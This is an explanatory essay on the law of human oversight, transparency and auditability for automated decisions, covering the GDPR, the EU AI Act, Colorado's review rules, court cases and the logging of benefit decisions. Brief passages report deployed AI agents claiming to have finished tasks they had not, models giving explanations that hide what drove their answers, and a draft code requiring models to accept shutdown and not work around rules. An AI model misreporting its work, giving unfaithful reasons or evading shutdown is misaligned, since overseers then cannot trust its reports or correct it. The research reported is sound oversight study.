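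Whether a human must approve decisions or only monitor them matters most when nobody gets to a case. If approval is required, the case stays undecided; otherwise the system's result takes effect. When a system proposes to stop someone's disability benefit, requiring approval keeps the money coming until an official has looked at the file. But a caller could die if an ambulance had to wait for approval. Legislators therefore have a good reason to require approval for harmful decisions that can wait, as California does for denials of medical care, and to rely on monitoring when delay would cause the harm.

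Baum and Laux add that working with a system can shape how its overseers judge cases. A clinician who has worked for years with an automated warning system in intensive care may have learned from it what counts as danger. She can still override it, but she may overlook the patients it misses. A judge who receives a defendant's risk score, by contrast, can compare it with her own reading of the case. To tell the two situations apart, Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means.

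### Review on request

An overseer who studies last week's results can improve how the system treats later cases, but someone the system has already refused needs a review of their own case. Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees that review when a company relies on a contract or on consent to make a solely automated decision. If a statute authorises the decision, Article 22(3) does not apply, and the statute must provide its own safeguards.

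The EU data protection authorities hold this reviewer to the same standard as someone whose involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22, and the reviewer must also consider anything the person affected adds. The GDPR's general time limit for answering requests is one month, with up to two more months for complex ones. Article 22(3) itself does not require the reviewer to be independent of the people who run the system, nor does it suspend the decision during the review.

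The UK's Article 22C covers all significant solely automated decisions under the country's general data protection rules, including those that a statute authorises. A decision counts as solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved in it, but Article 22C requires only "human intervention" in the review and doesn't say that it must be meaningful. A court would probably not accept a review in which a clerk confirms the refusal without reading it, since this would defeat the purpose of the right. The Secretary of State can also make regulations on how and when organisations must provide these safeguards.

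Colorado's procedure is more detailed. The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" in the statute itself. The company must designate a reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision and who:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- "does not default to the system output";
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

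The company doesn't have to give the reviewer source code or other trade secrets. Where human review applies, developers must supply instructions for it, so a small employer doesn't have to work out a purchased system's weaknesses on its own.

The Attorney General adopted rules under the statute on 19 November 2026, keeping the presumption that an output influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw that output. The recruitment specialist Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that a company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. He quotes the adopted text as providing that AI "may not assist" in the review. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the August draft contained the same two deadlines in Rule 7.7.

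Besides setting deadlines, the draft required an independent reviewer where feasible and a pause in the adverse outcome during the review where possible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. If a screening program rejects a family's rental application, the pause could matter more than the review, because without it the landlord may have let the flat to someone else by day 45.

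The ban on AI assistance prevents a company from answering a complaint about one program by running the file through another. It could also slow the review, because a reviewer with 400 pages of bank records might find the crucial payment faster with an AI search tool. It is unclear which tools the ban covers. MultiState describes the draft as forbidding the use of "ADMT", the statute's term for automated decision-making technology, and the statute excludes some tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information. If the ban follows that definition, a reviewer might be allowed to read a machine-made summary, but she would still have to consider the primary evidence.

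The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company that rejects 50,000 applicants a year may argue that it cannot reconsider them all. The August draft reversed the presumption about commercial reasonableness for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. For many people, review will be the only way to challenge a score, because the statute's separate right to correct wrong data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The Attorney General cannot enforce any of this while the order in xAI's lawsuit stands, and companies have 60 days to cure a violation.

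### AI agents and limits set in advance

All these rules assume there is a result to override or review. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions in sequence, may not produce a single result that stands out. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. By the end of the month the business had lost money. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, an improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

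Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and stable risks, and that its human oversight rules are a poor fit for agents, which people build to work with little human involvement. Many agents fall outside those rules anyway, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems and their intended use is not high-risk.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, illustrate the difficulty with an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of them an hour. If she has to approve every message, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at weekly totals, she may miss problems. Each time the agent declines a meeting with a student, it has a good reason, such as an earlier appointment with a journalist.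 But students tend to ask at short notice, so over the week the agent turns away mostly students, even though she considers supervising them one of her main duties.

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which people exercise much of their judgement before the agent starts. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- **Purposes:** what the agent should achieve, and which aim has priority in a conflict.
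- **Authorisation boundaries:** what it may and may not do, such as sending unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- **Considerations:** the values and duties it should weigh when no specific rule settles the matter, such as her commitment to her students.
- **Escalation triggers:** the conditions under which it must hand a matter back, such as high uncertainty or an unusual pattern of refusals.

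She then lets the agent work, inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Inspection can reveal commitments she had never written down because no one had tested them. To make this possible, the system must be able to represent reasons with exceptions, not only a flat list of rules, and keep records that she can realistically compare with the agenda. Her revisions must also take effect reliably and without long delay.

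In the vending-machine case, a rule against selling below cost would have prevented the losses on metal cubes if Claude had obeyed it. Probably nobody would have written a rule about giving away a games console, but a spending limit or a requirement to escalate unusual requests might have covered it.

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 because the records support monitoring and interpretation, while the triggers and revisions support overriding and stopping. But the approach would not satisfy every law on automated decisions. If an official sets limits and an agent then refuses housing benefit within them, the refusals would still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, because no person was involved in the individual cases. Only the cases that the agent hands back would receive a human decision. Where a statute gives the official discretion,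 fixing limits in advance also raises the old objection that doing so fetters that discretion.

The proposal has other limits, several of which Baum and colleagues discuss. An organisation can write an agenda and schedule inspections for show. The work takes a lot of time and attention from the person in charge. Their account also covers only one person supervising agents, and would need further work to apply to institutions or to several people who share the oversight. That leaves out government departments and most companies, the main subjects of the laws on automated decisions.

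Baum and colleagues also doubt that current agents meet their requirements. They cite a test of deployed agents by Shapira and others, who recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing tasks they had not completed, which is especially damaging here because an inspector may rely on such reports. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents if they cannot yet provide any anticipatory oversight those uses need. They leave open whether Article 14 would forbid such uses.

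Limits and stop buttons work only if the agent does not get around them. According to the trade publication THE Journal, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Article 14 requires a provider to give people the means to stop a system, while Microsoft's draft covers how the model should behave when they do. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so for now it describes an aim. Microsoft can also change the draft by itself, which it cannot do with Article 14.

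### Who had control when harm occurs

Suppose the call centre's software gives a low priority to a stroke patient who speaks in dialect, the dispatcher does not intervene, and the ambulance arrives too late. The family sues. The dispatcher's name is on the record, but a court still has to decide whether she was in control. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spanish and French law on this question in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). She proposes four conditions of effective human control:

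- access to the relevant information;
- a functional understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

The dispatcher would fail the first condition if she saw only the score and could not hear the call, and the second if nobody had told her about the dialect problem. If managers disciplined dispatchers for departing from the ranking, she would have no real possibility of contradicting it. If the software locked the order of ambulances, she would have no power to intervene. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability separately, as a source of evidence. Logging would not have given the dispatcher more time to react, though a log may prove that she had eleven seconds.

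In this account, poor oversight leads to liability only if the family shows that it caused the harm. Even if nobody can prove that a faster ambulance would have saved the patient, a court may compensate the family for the lost chance of survival under the loss-of-chance doctrine.

If the dispatcher lacked control, liability does not automatically pass to the call centre or the software company. The court has to find out who controlled the relevant conditions. If the software company knew about the dialect problem and didn't disclose it, the company may be at fault. If it warned the call centre and a manager ignored the warning, the call centre is the more likely defendant.

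Silva Urdaneta would let courts use Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act to decide how much care each party owed, but she does not treat breaching either article as enough to make a party liable. Because Spain and France have different rules on evidence and on employers' liability for their staff, the same late ambulance could lead to materially different results in the two countries.

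## Transparency: what must be disclosed, and to whom

Legislators have written separate disclosure rules for the official who decides, the person affected and the public, because a document that serves one of them is often useless to the others. In an emergency call centre that uses software to rank calls, for example, the dispatcher needs to know that the software has trouble with dialects so that she can correct for it. A stroke patient's family needs to know why the software put their call so far down the queue. People outside the call centre need to know that the software exists before they can ask about it.

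### The official who decides

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests and the foreseeable conditions that could make it dangerous or less accurate. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people. A provider that knew about the dialect problem would have to disclose it there.

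The instructions go to the call centre, however, so they help the dispatcher only if her employer uses them in training. What the provider discloses under Article 13 also depends on what it has tested, so a company that never tested its software on dialects may have nothing to report about them. Like the Act's rules on oversight, Article 13 will not apply before December 2027.

UK public authorities have a much older duty to inform themselves, which comes from a 1976 dispute about schools. The newly elected council of Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. It then had to select pupils for the grammar schools before the new school year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary doubted that the council could do this in time, judged its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out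 the old plan.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the Education Secretary. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (2023) quotes Lord Diplock, who said a court must ask whether the minister asked himself the right question and took "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". The Education Secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

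In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) applies the Tameside duty to officials who act on an AI system's recommendations. (He is not the Aziz Huq who argues against a right to a human decision.) He argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

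Suppose a council officer decides who gets emergency housing, and a program ranks the applicants by risk. On Samiul Huq's argument, the council should find out whether anyone has tested the program on people like these applicants, and whether it predicts what matters under the housing statute. A program could predict rent arrears very accurately but be little help in identifying who is in danger. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where the key input data came from or how good it was.

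The difficulty is that the courts demand little. In 2014 the Plantagenet Alliance, a group that wanted a say in the reburial of King Richard III, lost a High Court case over the government's failure to consult more widely. The judges held that what to look into is mainly the authority's decision. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed.

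Samiul Huq reports that Paul Craig, author of a leading administrative law textbook, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig suggests closer review when AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision. This reasoning holds for a council that asked nothing about the system. But a council that had read the supplier's test results would probably satisfy the court, even if the tests included nobody like the applicant, so Craig's doubt seems justified.

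### The affected person

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions without being asked, because someone who does not know that a program assessed her has no reason to ask how it works. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. In both cases, the organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the decision for her. Article 15 lets her request the same information later.

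These duties certainly apply to solely automated decisions, but they may not apply if an official was meaningfully involved. The person affected may then hear nothing about the program, however much it influenced the official. Samiul Huq points out that the UK's new safeguards have the same limit, which is one reason he turns to Tameside.

The AI Act goes further. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output, so a bank could not avoid giving an explanation by having an employee sign each refusal.

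The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, or cases where EU law already provides such an explanation. It depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed, so for now most people in the EU who want to know why a program rejected them have to rely on the GDPR.

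### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

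In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligation, although the agency had disclosed nothing more since.

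CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data about her that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna judges had reason to want a check, because the information the agency had sent CK showed that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused a €10 contract because of the real assessment. They asked the CJEU how much she was entitled to know.

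In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to produce a particular result. The court derived this from the purpose of the right, since a person cannot properly contest a solely automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the agency used and how, even if the agency's system is complicated. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In CK's case, the agency also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her.

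The CJEU did not let the agency decide for itself what was a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold protected information, or data about other people, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not let a member state fix the result of this balancing in advance. The Consiglio di Stato had gone further in the Italian teacher cases and did not let software suppliers plead confidentiality at all.

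This is a sensible compromise, but CK may have to trust a judge's or regulator's reading of a model she never sees. The judge or regulator may in turn need an expert to read it, as the Vienna court did. The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK first won in court, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### The public

CK at least knew that an agency had scored her. Public registers are meant to help people who do not know they have been scored, as well as journalists and charities who want to examine a system before it harms anyone. In November 2021 the UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records online. Use of the template became compulsory across central government in 2024 (Data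 in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025).

Departments were slow to comply at first. The register held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. By April 2026 it held 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's policy site. The government also says it met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March 2025.

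According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, that target excluded arm's-length bodies (public agencies that operate at some distance from ministries) and tools that departments had overlooked or introduced after March 2025. The figure of 125 shows that the register is growing, but not what share of tools it covers, because nobody outside government knows the total number of tools.

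The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows public bodies to withhold information if publishing it would, for example, prejudice law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people to game a process. Some of these exemptions are reasonable, since a tax authority can hardly publish the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check. But the exemptions are most likely to apply to policing and fraud detection, where a false result can do the most damage.

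Other countries struggle even with simpler duties. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, University of Sydney researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). In the United States, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agency, ICE, have not met even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration.

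### When an authority may not rely on a system it cannot explain

A British department that withholds details from the register may keep using the tool, but French law attaches a heavier consequence to secrecy. In 2018 the French Parliament amended the 1978 data protection act to let public authorities base more individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Opponents challenged the change before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French statutes against the constitution. They argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual cases and, if a self-learning algorithm rewrote its own rules, would no longer know which rules they had applied.

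In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the change. An algorithm of this kind applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, the judges reasoned, so the authority has not abandoned its powers. But they read strict conditions into the law:

- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request.
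- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.

The judges concluded from the duty to explain that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming a protected interest, such as public security.

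They also held that the authority must have mastery (*maîtrise*) of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it applied the algorithm to her case. The authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This still allows some systems that learn. Suppose a city trains a model on old applications for childcare places, tests it and leaves it unchanged until officials approve a new version. The model does not revise its own rules, so it passes that part of the test. A model that adjusted itself every night to the latest applications would fail, unless someone approved each adjustment. The city must also be able to explain the unchanged model in detail, which may be difficult if it is a neural network with millions of parameters.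 An amendment on this duty in the Assemblée nationale closely matches the judges' wording, and its sponsors gave deep learning as an example of what it would rule out.

The French rule thus makes transparency a limit on delegation. An authority that cannot explain a system may still use it for advice, but a person must then make her own contribution to the decision. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, the obvious way to evade the rule is token approval. A French report published by the government information site Vie publique finds that doubts persist about how much people contribute to decisions that authorities describe as only partly automated. The rule also binds only public authorities, so it would not have helped CK against a credit agency.

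### Explanations that do not match the cause

The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" and the French demand for mastery both depend on the explanation being true. An accurate explanation can still be useless, as a formula with 300 variables would be to most people. An explanation can also be clear and convincing but have little to do with what produced the result, which is harder to notice. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. The problem is more pressing with language models, which can write a plausible reason for almost any outcome.

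In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning a model writes before answering discloses what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not assume that a detailed explanation was an honest one.

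The hints were artificial, and newer models have since replaced both of these. But a similar mismatch appears in a much simpler task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, the correct answer, it described a different method: carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

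For credit decisions, the most relevant test is in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which examines the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. The researchers asked language models to make a prediction about a case and then alter the case so that their prediction would change. Without instructions to keep the change small, the models usually altered so much that the changes revealed little about what had mattered. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, they usually altered too little, and the prediction stayed the same. A bank that used such a model to write its refusal letters might advise people to make changes that would not get them the loan.

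Later evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to slightly different questions. This was true of every model they studied, and a model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, were badly misleading. An organisation that reads thousands of explanations may still learn a good deal from them, but someone in CK's position receives only one and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

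An official who asks an AI adviser for its reasons has the same problem. The reply may be worth reading, but it is poor evidence that the system is reliable, so it should not be enough to satisfy the Tameside duty. A safer method is to change one fact at a time, run the system again and see whether the result changes. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each change should be tested several times. This requires access to the system, which officials can demand from a supplier but applicants seldom have.

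### A loan refusal explained badly and well

Suppose a nurse applies online for a loan. She takes home €2,400 a month and already pays €720 of it on other debts. The lender's program approves anyone with at least 600 points, and it calculates her score as follows:

| Factor | Her record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 660 |
| Late payments in the past year (25 points each) | 2 | −50 |
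| Debt repayments above 25% of income (4 points per percentage point) | 30% | −20 |
| Less than a year at current address | 8 months | −5 |
| **Total** | | **585** |

The lender could write that its automated system considered her payment history, debts and other information, and that her application did not meet its criteria. This would be accurate, but it would give her nothing to check or dispute. CK received a similar explanation when the agency told her about "equal weighting".

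Now suppose the lender uses a language model to write the letter, and the letter gives her short time at her address as the reason for the refusal. This reason is specific and plausible, and she did lose five points for it. But if she waits four months and reapplies with nothing else changed, she will have 590 points and the lender will refuse her again.

An adequate letter might read: "Our program refused your application, and no member of staff reviewed it. The main reasons were your late payments to your phone company in March and your electricity supplier in June, and the share of your income that goes to existing debts. The program would have approved your application if you had made only one late payment, or if your debt repayments had been €630 a month or less. Your time at your address counted slightly against you but did not change the result."

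The lender can confirm each of these statements by running the program again with the changed figures. Repayments of €630 would be 26.25 per cent of her income. She would then lose 5 points instead of 20, and her score would be exactly 600. The letter names the data that mattered and describes the program's role, as Article 86 will require. It does not disclose the point values, so the lender keeps most of its formula secret.

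It also lets her find a mistake. She paid the March phone bill on time, and her bank statement proves it. If the lender corrects the record, her score rises to 610 and she gets the loan.

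## Auditability: records that show who decided what

Auditability depends on records like the one the lender kept of which late payments it counted against the nurse, which allowed her to prove its mistake. If the lender had stored only her total of 585 points, nobody could have traced the error to her March phone bill.

People use "auditability" for three different things. An event log, which the system usually writes automatically, lists what the system did and when. Documentation describes the system itself, including its purpose, design and test results. An audit in the accountant's sense is an examination by an outsider, who compares the system or its records with some standard. This examination need not involve the logs, since an auditor could test a program's average results without opening any applicant's file.

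### Logs and documentation under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems under the AI Act to allow for the automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. For most systems the Act does not list the events, and the appliedAI Institute points out in *Record-keeping* that it gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The log of a program that assesses benefit claims would probably show that it processed a certain claim on 12 June and recommended stopping the payment, but the provider has some freedom to decide what else to include.

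Article 12 is more precise about remote biometric identification, where the log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. In the railway company's case, an investigator could find out which two employees had confirmed a match.

Providers must keep their logs for at least six months under Article 19 (published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) (European Commission text) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, but each must keep only the logs under its control. When a benefits office uses a program that runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold most of the logs, and an investigator may have to request logs from both.

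Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give authorities the information they need to assess whether the system complies with the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's version, how it relates to earlier versions, and the versions of the software it needs. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds in *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* that the documentation must describe the system's limitations, its foreseeable unintended outcomes and its human oversight measures. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

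An investigator can use this file to establish what the provider knew and intended. If the file describes a screen on which officers can only confirm a recommendation, the provider never gave them a practical way to reject one. The investigator needs the logs to find out what happened to a particular claimant.

Providers must keep the documentation for ten years but may have to keep the logs for only six months. Three years after a disputed decision, a court could read how the system was supposed to work but might find no record of what it did. Disputes can easily last that long, as CK's dispute over her phone contract did.

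None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logging rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, such as education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

### What the log leaves out

Article 12 expressly requires the log to name the person who reviewed an output only for biometric identification. Even then, the log need not show what the reviewer saw, how long she looked or why she agreed.

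It is especially hard to reconstruct how an officer came to accept a recommendation. The system will probably log an override because it changes something, but an acceptance may appear as a single click whether the officer studied the file or ignored it. Evidence that she studied the file may also be in a different program. Officers usually read payslips in their office's case management software, which Article 12 does not cover unless it forms part of the high-risk system.

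Organisations have to document their oversight in some way, because Article 26 requires them to assign it to competent people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that many teams assume an organisation chart is enough. It wants to see the reviewer's name and authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is better evidence than a chart, but most of it shows only that someone could have intervened. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a court needs to know whether the reviewer examined the particular case in dispute.

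Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) propose a fuller record, called "decision–action lineage", in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. It links the source data, the model's inference and recommendation, the decision, the action and its effects, with a separate entry for each stage. Without separate entries, a recommendation, a decision and its execution can easily end up as one line in a database, such as "benefit stopped 1 July". That line does not show whether a person decided to stop the benefit or the payment system acted directly on the recommendation.

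### A record for one benefits decision

Suppose a school cleaner receives €310 a month in housing benefit. A program compares the income she has declared with her employer's payroll data, finds that her pay in May was above the limit, and recommends stopping the benefit. An officer reviews the case. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Income check 4.2, installed on 3 March |
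| Inputs | Declared income €1,200 a month; pay in May €1,800; income limit €1,600 |
| Output | "Income above limit. Stop benefit from 1 July." |
| Information shown | Recommendation and May total at 10:02; officer opened the May payslip at 10:04 |
| Time spent | 11 minutes, from 10:02 to 10:13 |
| Reviewer | Officer 217, with authority to continue, reduce or stop the benefit |
| Reviewer's reasons | "€450 of the May pay is back pay for February to April. Regular pay is now €1,350, which is under the limit. Benefit falls by 40% of the €150 rise." |
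| Departure from output | Yes: reduced instead of stopped |
| Final act | Officer 217 set the benefit at €250 from 1 July at 10:13; letter sent at 10:20 |

If the cleaner complains that a machine cut her benefit, several of these fields will not help answer her. The model version, inputs and output describe what the program did, and they would be the same if the office had carried out every recommendation automatically. The final act, such as a signature, shows only that someone used the officer's account to approve the change.

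The reviewer's reasons are much better evidence when read together with the information she was shown. The officer mentions back pay, which appears on the payslip but not in the program's output, and she had opened the payslip nine minutes before she approved the change. Her decision also departed from the output, which confirms that she was able to disagree with the program and did. Together, these entries come about as close as a record can to proving that a person decided.

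If the program had been right, the officer would have agreed with it and the departure field would read "no". That should not count against her. An investigator would then have to rely on her reasons and the documents she opened, so an office that records only overrides will have no evidence that its officers reviewed a case carefully before agreeing with the program.

Suppose instead that the office's record shows that she saw only the recommendation, opened no documents, approved it after nine seconds and wrote "agree". The EU data protection authorities expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. She never opened the payslip, so unless she had seen it elsewhere, she cannot have considered it, and the record comes close to disproving that she made the decision. The time alone would be weaker evidence, because an experienced officer may need only 40 seconds for a simple case. A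 very short time can still count heavily against a review, but a long one proves little, since a file left open over lunch will show an hour of apparent study.

Reasons are easy to fake, because a language model can write a paragraph that mentions the back pay and the officer can paste it in unread. The record should state whether software drafted the reasons, and an investigator should compare them with those in other files, since the same sentence in 300 refusals suggests that it wasn't written about any particular case. It also helps if the officer notes her view before she sees the output, as one of Colorado's proposed standards recognised. The office has an interest in how the entries read, so it should store them in a way that prevents its own staff from quietly altering them later.

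Records like these might have helped Uber in the Amsterdam case.

### Models that change and logs that expire

The income check in the cleaner's case follows fixed rules, so an investigator can enter the same figures again and get the same result. A language model may produce a different recommendation from the same file the second time, because it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually chooses partly at random. Operators can turn off most of the randomness, but small differences in how servers process requests can still change the answer.

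An office that uses a language model therefore has to save the original output when the model produces it, along with the instructions and documents that went in. Running the model again cannot recover a lost recommendation, but it can show that the recommendation depended partly on chance. If ten runs on the cleaner's file produce seven recommendations to stop her benefit and three to continue it, the office has good reason to distrust the model on files like hers.

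Saving the model's written reasoning as well would not close the gap, because that reasoning only partly records how the model reached its output (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

Suppliers also replace their models. An office that uses a model over the internet may find, a year after a disputed decision, that the supplier has withdrawn the version it used. An investigator could learn from the Annex IV documentation how that version related to the one before, but she could not test it. The office could require the supplier by contract to keep old versions available until the time for appeals has passed. It should also record which version it used for each decision. If the supplier installs an update on a Wednesday, two claimants with the same income may get different recommendations on Tuesday and Thursday, and an investigator would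 need the version numbers to explain the difference.

These precautions all mean keeping more data, much of it personal. The cleaner's record contains her pay, and a full file might include her children's names or an illness. The GDPR forbids organisations from keeping identifiable data longer than they need it. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, explains that the six-month minimum gives organisations a baseline for their retention schedules. Under Articles 19 and 26, data protection law can override that minimum.

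Neither law states how long an office should keep the record of a benefits decision. A reasonable period would run until the claimant can no longer appeal, or until any appeal has ended. The office could delete logs of routine technical events earlier, once the minimum retention period has passed, and could store a reference to the payslip instead of a second copy.

The record also contains data about the officer. A manager who sees from the log that she spends eleven minutes on each file may press her to spend five, which would weaken the review that the log was meant to verify.

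### New York City's audits of hiring tools

An outside audit can fail because records are missing, even when the auditor has legal authority. State auditors in New York had this problem in 2025 when they examined how public agencies used AI. The prison service used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls but had no formal plan to reduce bias or measure the system's error rate. The vendor claimed to have dealt with bias, but the auditors could not verify how well, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025).

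New York City has tried to make private companies bring in auditors themselves. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, says on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

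The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not forbid a low ratio but relies on publicity, which is meant to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to stop buying them.

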